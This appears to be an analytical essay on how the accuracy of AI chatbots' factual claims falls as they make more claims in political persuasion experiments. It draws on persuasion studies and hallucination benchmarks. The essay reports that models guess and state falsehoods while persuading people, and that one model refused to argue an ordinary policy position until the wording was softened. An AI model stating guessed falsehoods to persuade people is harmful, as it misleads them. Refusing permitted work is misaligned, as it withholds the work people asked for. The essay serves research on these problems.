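The fairest comparison with 2025 is between models that made a similar number of claims. gpt-5.6-terra made about 8.5 claims per conversation. In the third 2025 experiment, models that averaged between 8 and 11 claims were 78–84% accurate. By the same kind of measurement, gpt-5.6-terra's error rate was between a sixth and a quarter of theirs.

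Some of that improvement may come from the choice of issues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr wanted to study persuasion where it happens, so they picked 60 issues on which the 2025 chatbots had been unusually persuasive. Even the least persuasive of these ranked above about two-thirds of the original pool. Chatbots in 2025 tended to persuade more when they made more claims, so these may be issues with plenty of good evidence for the chatbot's side. Calculating the 2025 models' accuracy on the same 60 issues would remove this problem. The fact-checker also searched a later version of the web. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points or more.

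### Whether newer models can say more

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cautiously suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without the same loss of accuracy. They note that they tested one model at one time. The evidence that it provided more information is that it made 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the 2025 average.

That average is easy to exceed because it includes very small models and prompts that didn't ask for facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt, or about 4.3 per message. With the same instructions, the newer model made fewer than half as many claims per message and fewer than a third as many per conversation.

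The conversations were also shorter, with a maximum of six rounds. If the newer chatbot had sent 6.5 messages per conversation, as OpenAI's models did under that prompt in 2025, and kept making claims at the same rate, it would have made about 13 claims. That is about half of GPT-4o's total, so the shorter conversations account for roughly a quarter of the gap.

These results do not show how accurate gpt-5.6-terra would be at 28 claims. At 8.5 claims, it made about 0.4 errors per conversation. To remain 90% accurate at 28 claims, it could make at most about 2.8 errors, so no more than 13% of the extra claims could be false. If 27% of them were false, its accuracy would fall to about 80%. That 16-point loss would be the same as GPT-4o's, even though gpt-5.6-terra started from a much better position.

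The 2025 loss of accuracy was a difference between the information prompt and others. This experiment used only one prompt, so the same comparison can't be made for gpt-5.6-terra. The model might be 99% accurate when nobody asks for evidence, or 96% accurate whatever the prompt.

### Small signs of a decline

The published averages do contain a hint that conversations with more claims were slightly less accurate. Pooling all the claims gives 95.7%, while averaging the conversations gives 96.2%. The pooled figure gives more weight to conversations with many claims, so it can be lower only if those conversations tended to be less accurate. In symbols,

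$$\text{pooled accuracy} = \text{average accuracy} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n, a)}{\bar{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of claims in a conversation, $a$ is its accuracy, $\bar{n}$ is the average number of claims (8.8, leaving out conversations with none) and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when accuracy tends to fall as the number of claims rises. Here it is about −4.4.

Converting this to a rate of decline requires the standard deviation of the number of claims. If that is between five and seven, which seems plausible for an average of about nine, accuracy fell by 0.1 or 0.2 points for each additional claim. The closed models in the 2025 experiments lost between 0.6 and 1.3 points per added claim when they received the information prompt. Those figures compare different prompts, while this estimate compares conversations under the same prompt, so only the 2025 figures would include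 any drop in accuracy caused by the prompt itself.

The labels provide another small test. People who knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them kept talking for slightly longer, so it made more claims to them:

| What participants saw | Messages per conversation | Claims per conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 4.0 | 8.0 | 96.3% |
| AI notice | 4.2 | 8.4 | 95.6% |
| AI notice and persuasive purpose | 4.4 | 8.9 | 95.2% |

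The researchers assigned the labels at random, and the chatbot had no information about which label a person had seen. Comparing the first row with the last gives a marginal error rate of about 14%, several times the 3.7% error rate without a label. Facts exhaustion predicts a difference in this direction.

This result is weak evidence. The difference in accuracy is about one percentage point, which is roughly twice its standard error, based on a rough calculation from the published confidence interval. The label also made people more likely to object. About 15.5% of those who knew the chatbot's purpose used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no label. A chatbot answering objections may need different facts from one choosing its own argument, and it may be less accurate on those facts.

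Accuracy varied much more between issues. It ranged from 83.5% to 99.3%, with a median of 96.4%, and was below 90% on five of the 60 issues. Facts exhaustion would produce differences like these, because some positions have less good evidence behind them, but so would other causes, such as some issues being harder to fact-check. Chance also widens the range. The issue with the fewest claims had only 69, and an issue with that many claims and a true accuracy of 96% could easily have a measured accuracy of 92%.

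The number of claims also varied by issue, from 69 to 487. With about 25 people per issue, that is roughly 3 to 19 claims per conversation. On the issues with the most claims, gpt-5.6-terra made claims at a rate closer to GPT-4o's in 2025. A useful next step would be to check whether accuracy on those issues alone fell between the first message and the last.

### A chatbot held to human length

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. In the three studies of political attitudes, they gave all the models the 2025 strategy of persuading with information. Without limits on length, the models averaged about 37 claims per conversation, slightly more than Grok-3 in 2025. Newer models in general evidently still make many claims, although gpt-5.6-terra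 made fewer.

These experiments were mainly meant to compare AI with human persuaders, including championship debaters and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive. To test whether this was because it could deliver more information in the time available, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition in which the models had to write at about the debaters' length and speed, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message. This cut the average number of claims to about 12.

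For the question of why accuracy falls, this is the closest thing to a direct test in the persuasion research. The 2025 comparison changed the strategy and the number of claims together. Here the models followed the same strategy in both conditions, and what changed was how much they could write. (The delay affected the person waiting, but should have had little effect on which facts the model chose.)

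If models use up their best evidence in making 37 claims, the 12 claims they make under the limit should be clearly more accurate. If the information prompt instead leads models to choose obscure or overly precise claims from the start, accuracy should be about the same with and without the limit. Suppose accuracy was 75% without the limit, which is about 9 errors in 37 claims. If accuracy was also 75% with the limit, the 12 claims would include 3 errors, and the marginal error rate (the rate among the 25 additional claims) would be 25%. If accuracy was 90% with the limit, the marginal error rate would be about 32%.

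The article's main text doesn't give the accuracy of either condition, so it leaves the test unresolved. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. They have published the measures they computed from each transcript, which should allow other researchers to compare the two conditions. They keep the transcripts private, partly because these often contain personal data, so outsiders can't easily present the models with their claims again in a new session.

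### What the length limit changes

Even with the accuracy figures, the comparison would have some complications. The limit shortened messages by about 81% but reduced the number of claims by only about 68%:

| | No limit | Human length and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | 37 | 12 |
| Words per claim | 52 | 29 |
| Claims per message, roughly | 5.7 | 1.9 |

The models seem to have cut more explanation than evidence. This could make their claims less accurate, because 29 words per claim leaves less room to add that a finding applied only to one city or that other studies disagree. It could also affect the measurement, because a claim without its context is harder to look up. Both effects would make the shorter messages seem less accurate, and might hide some of the improvement that facts exhaustion predicts.

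Higher accuracy with the limit would not settle whether models run out of true claims. At these rates, a chatbot writes about 1,900 words in a conversation without the limit and about 350 with it, so explanations based on long context, or on early errors leading to later ones, would also predict higher accuracy in the shorter conversations. The comparison separates the effect of volume from that of strategy well, but it is less useful for explaining why volume matters.

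The way the researchers enforced the limit could help a little. Models tended to miss the word target, so each day the researchers gave each model a new one:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations already complete. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, its next target would be 42 words, to bring the final average down to 51. Each model therefore worked under several limits while its strategy stayed the same. Comparing its accuracy across those limits would show whether modest changes in length matter, though a range of perhaps 20 words may be too narrow to show much.

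With no word limit, gpt-5.6-terra made about as many claims per message as the 2026 models that had to write at human length. Those models made nearly three times as many when they could write freely (see the table). The 96% accuracy of gpt-5.6-terra was therefore measured at the low end of the number of claims current models make under this kind of prompt.

### Many claims, and accurate ones

Three of the closed models in the 2025 experiments made about 16 accurate claims per conversation under the information prompt, although their total numbers of claims differed. If that limit still applied, a model that made 37 claims would be only 43% accurate. At 90% accuracy, it would be making about 33 true claims, twice as many as the 2025 models. Each 2026 model's accuracy and claim count together would show whether the limit had moved.

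Some indirect evidence suggests that accuracy in 2026 depended on more than the number of claims. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, total claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion and accurate claims for only 75%. Some groups must have been more accurate than others, because if accurate claims were the same fraction of the total in every group, the two percentages would be equal.

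There are two likely explanations for that. Groups with similar numbers of claims might have differed in accuracy, for instance because one model guesses more than another. Or the number of accurate claims might have levelled off in the groups that made the most claims, as facts exhaustion predicts, while persuasion kept rising. The wide variation between models suggests that differences in accuracy played some part, but it doesn't rule out levelling off.

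The gap between 89% and 75% also fits poorly with the 2025 finding that extra inaccurate claims added almost nothing to persuasion. If false claims don't persuade, the number of accurate claims should be the better predictor. But with only 13 groups, a rough 95% interval for the 75% figure runs from 36% to 92%, treating the groups as independent. That is too wide to conclude that a false claim persuades people as well as a true one.

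Each claim late in a long conversation may add less persuasion than an earlier one. Hackenburg and colleagues related opinion change to the logarithm of the number of claims. After this adjustment, they no longer detected a difference between AI and human persuaders. Humans were 0.9 points less persuasive, with an interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more. In this model, tripling the number of claims always adds the same amount of persuasion, so going from 12 claims to 37 adds about as much as going from 4 to 12, but takes 25 extra claims instead of 8. If later claims are also more often false, errors per point of persuasion rise both because each point takes more claims and because a larger share of them are false.

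### How readily newer models guess

Running short of true claims lowers a model's accuracy only if the model guesses instead of stopping, and current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers, measures this with difficult factual questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Like Kalai and colleagues, the firm objects to tests that reward guessing. When it introduced the test in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

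The main score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. This matches a 50% confidence threshold in Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme. It is much better than rewarding every guess, but a chatbot that used the same threshold in conversation would still include claims with a 45% chance of being false.

The firm also calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

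$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect answers}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, which is the situation that facts exhaustion is about. A model that knew 90% of the answers and guessed wrongly on the rest would have an error rate of 10% but a hallucination rate of 100%.

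In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, both at their maximum reasoning effort. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and on the revised test the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Because the questions changed, small differences between the two dates are hard to interpret, but a difference this large can still be interpreted.

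A model can know more than another and still be less reliable. On the revised test, Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and had a main score of 46. Its incorrect answers must therefore have come to about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's main score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly:

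| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| Incorrect | 22 | 5 |
| Partial or no answer | 10 | 37 |
| Incorrect, as a share of correct and incorrect answers | 24% | 7% |

(The second column adds to 101 because of rounding.) Claude Fable 5.1 knew more of the answers, but a larger share of what it stated was false because it attempted many more of the questions it couldn't answer. Similarly, GPT-4.5 was less accurate than GPT-3.5 in one of the 2025 persuasion experiments.

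### From quiz questions to persuasion

Suppose that four models each had 20 true claims to make on a housing policy, and that someone asked each of them for 30. If they treated the other ten places as they treat quiz questions they can't answer, this would be the result:

| Hallucination rate | Model with that rate | False claims | Total claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.4 | 20.4 | 98% |
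| 11% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 21.1 | 95% |
| 51% | GPT-6 Astra | 5.1 | 25.1 | 80% |
| 92% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.2 | 29.2 | 68% |

All four models would be fully accurate if the request stopped at 20. A large difference between models could therefore go unnoticed in an ordinary conversation and appear only once they ran out of true claims. Real models don't divide their knowledge so neatly, and instructions to persuade might make a normally cautious model guess more.

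This may help explain why 96% of gpt-5.6-terra's claims were accurate. If terra guesses about as readily as its sibling, GPT-5.6 Sol, caution is unlikely to be the reason. More probably, terra could choose which facts to mention, which a quiz doesn't allow, and had enough good evidence for about four messages. If so, its accuracy should fall steeply when someone pushes it past that evidence. However, the two models may behave differently, so Sol's 92% rate may not apply to terra.

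The chatbot sometimes refused, apparently because of the subject rather than a lack of facts. In preliminary tests, it declined half the time to argue for a flat tax that would raise taxes on people with lower incomes, and offered to compare tax policies instead. After Rauchfleisch and Jungherr softened the wording of the position, it argued for it in all ten attempts. In the main experiment, it turned down the persuasive role at the start of five of the 1,500 conversations. These refusals don't show that the model would stop arguing when it ran short of evidence.

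A good test would combine the two kinds of measurement by giving Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol the information prompt on the same issues, once with room for about 10 claims and once for about 40, in equally long conversations. If running out of facts is the main cause of the fall in accuracy, the two models should be similarly accurate at 10 claims on issues they know well. At 40, Argon should either stay accurate by making fewer claims than requested or become vaguer, while Sol should keep adding claims and make many more errors. If Sol is already much less accurate at 10 claims, the better explanation would be that it applies a low standard to every claim.
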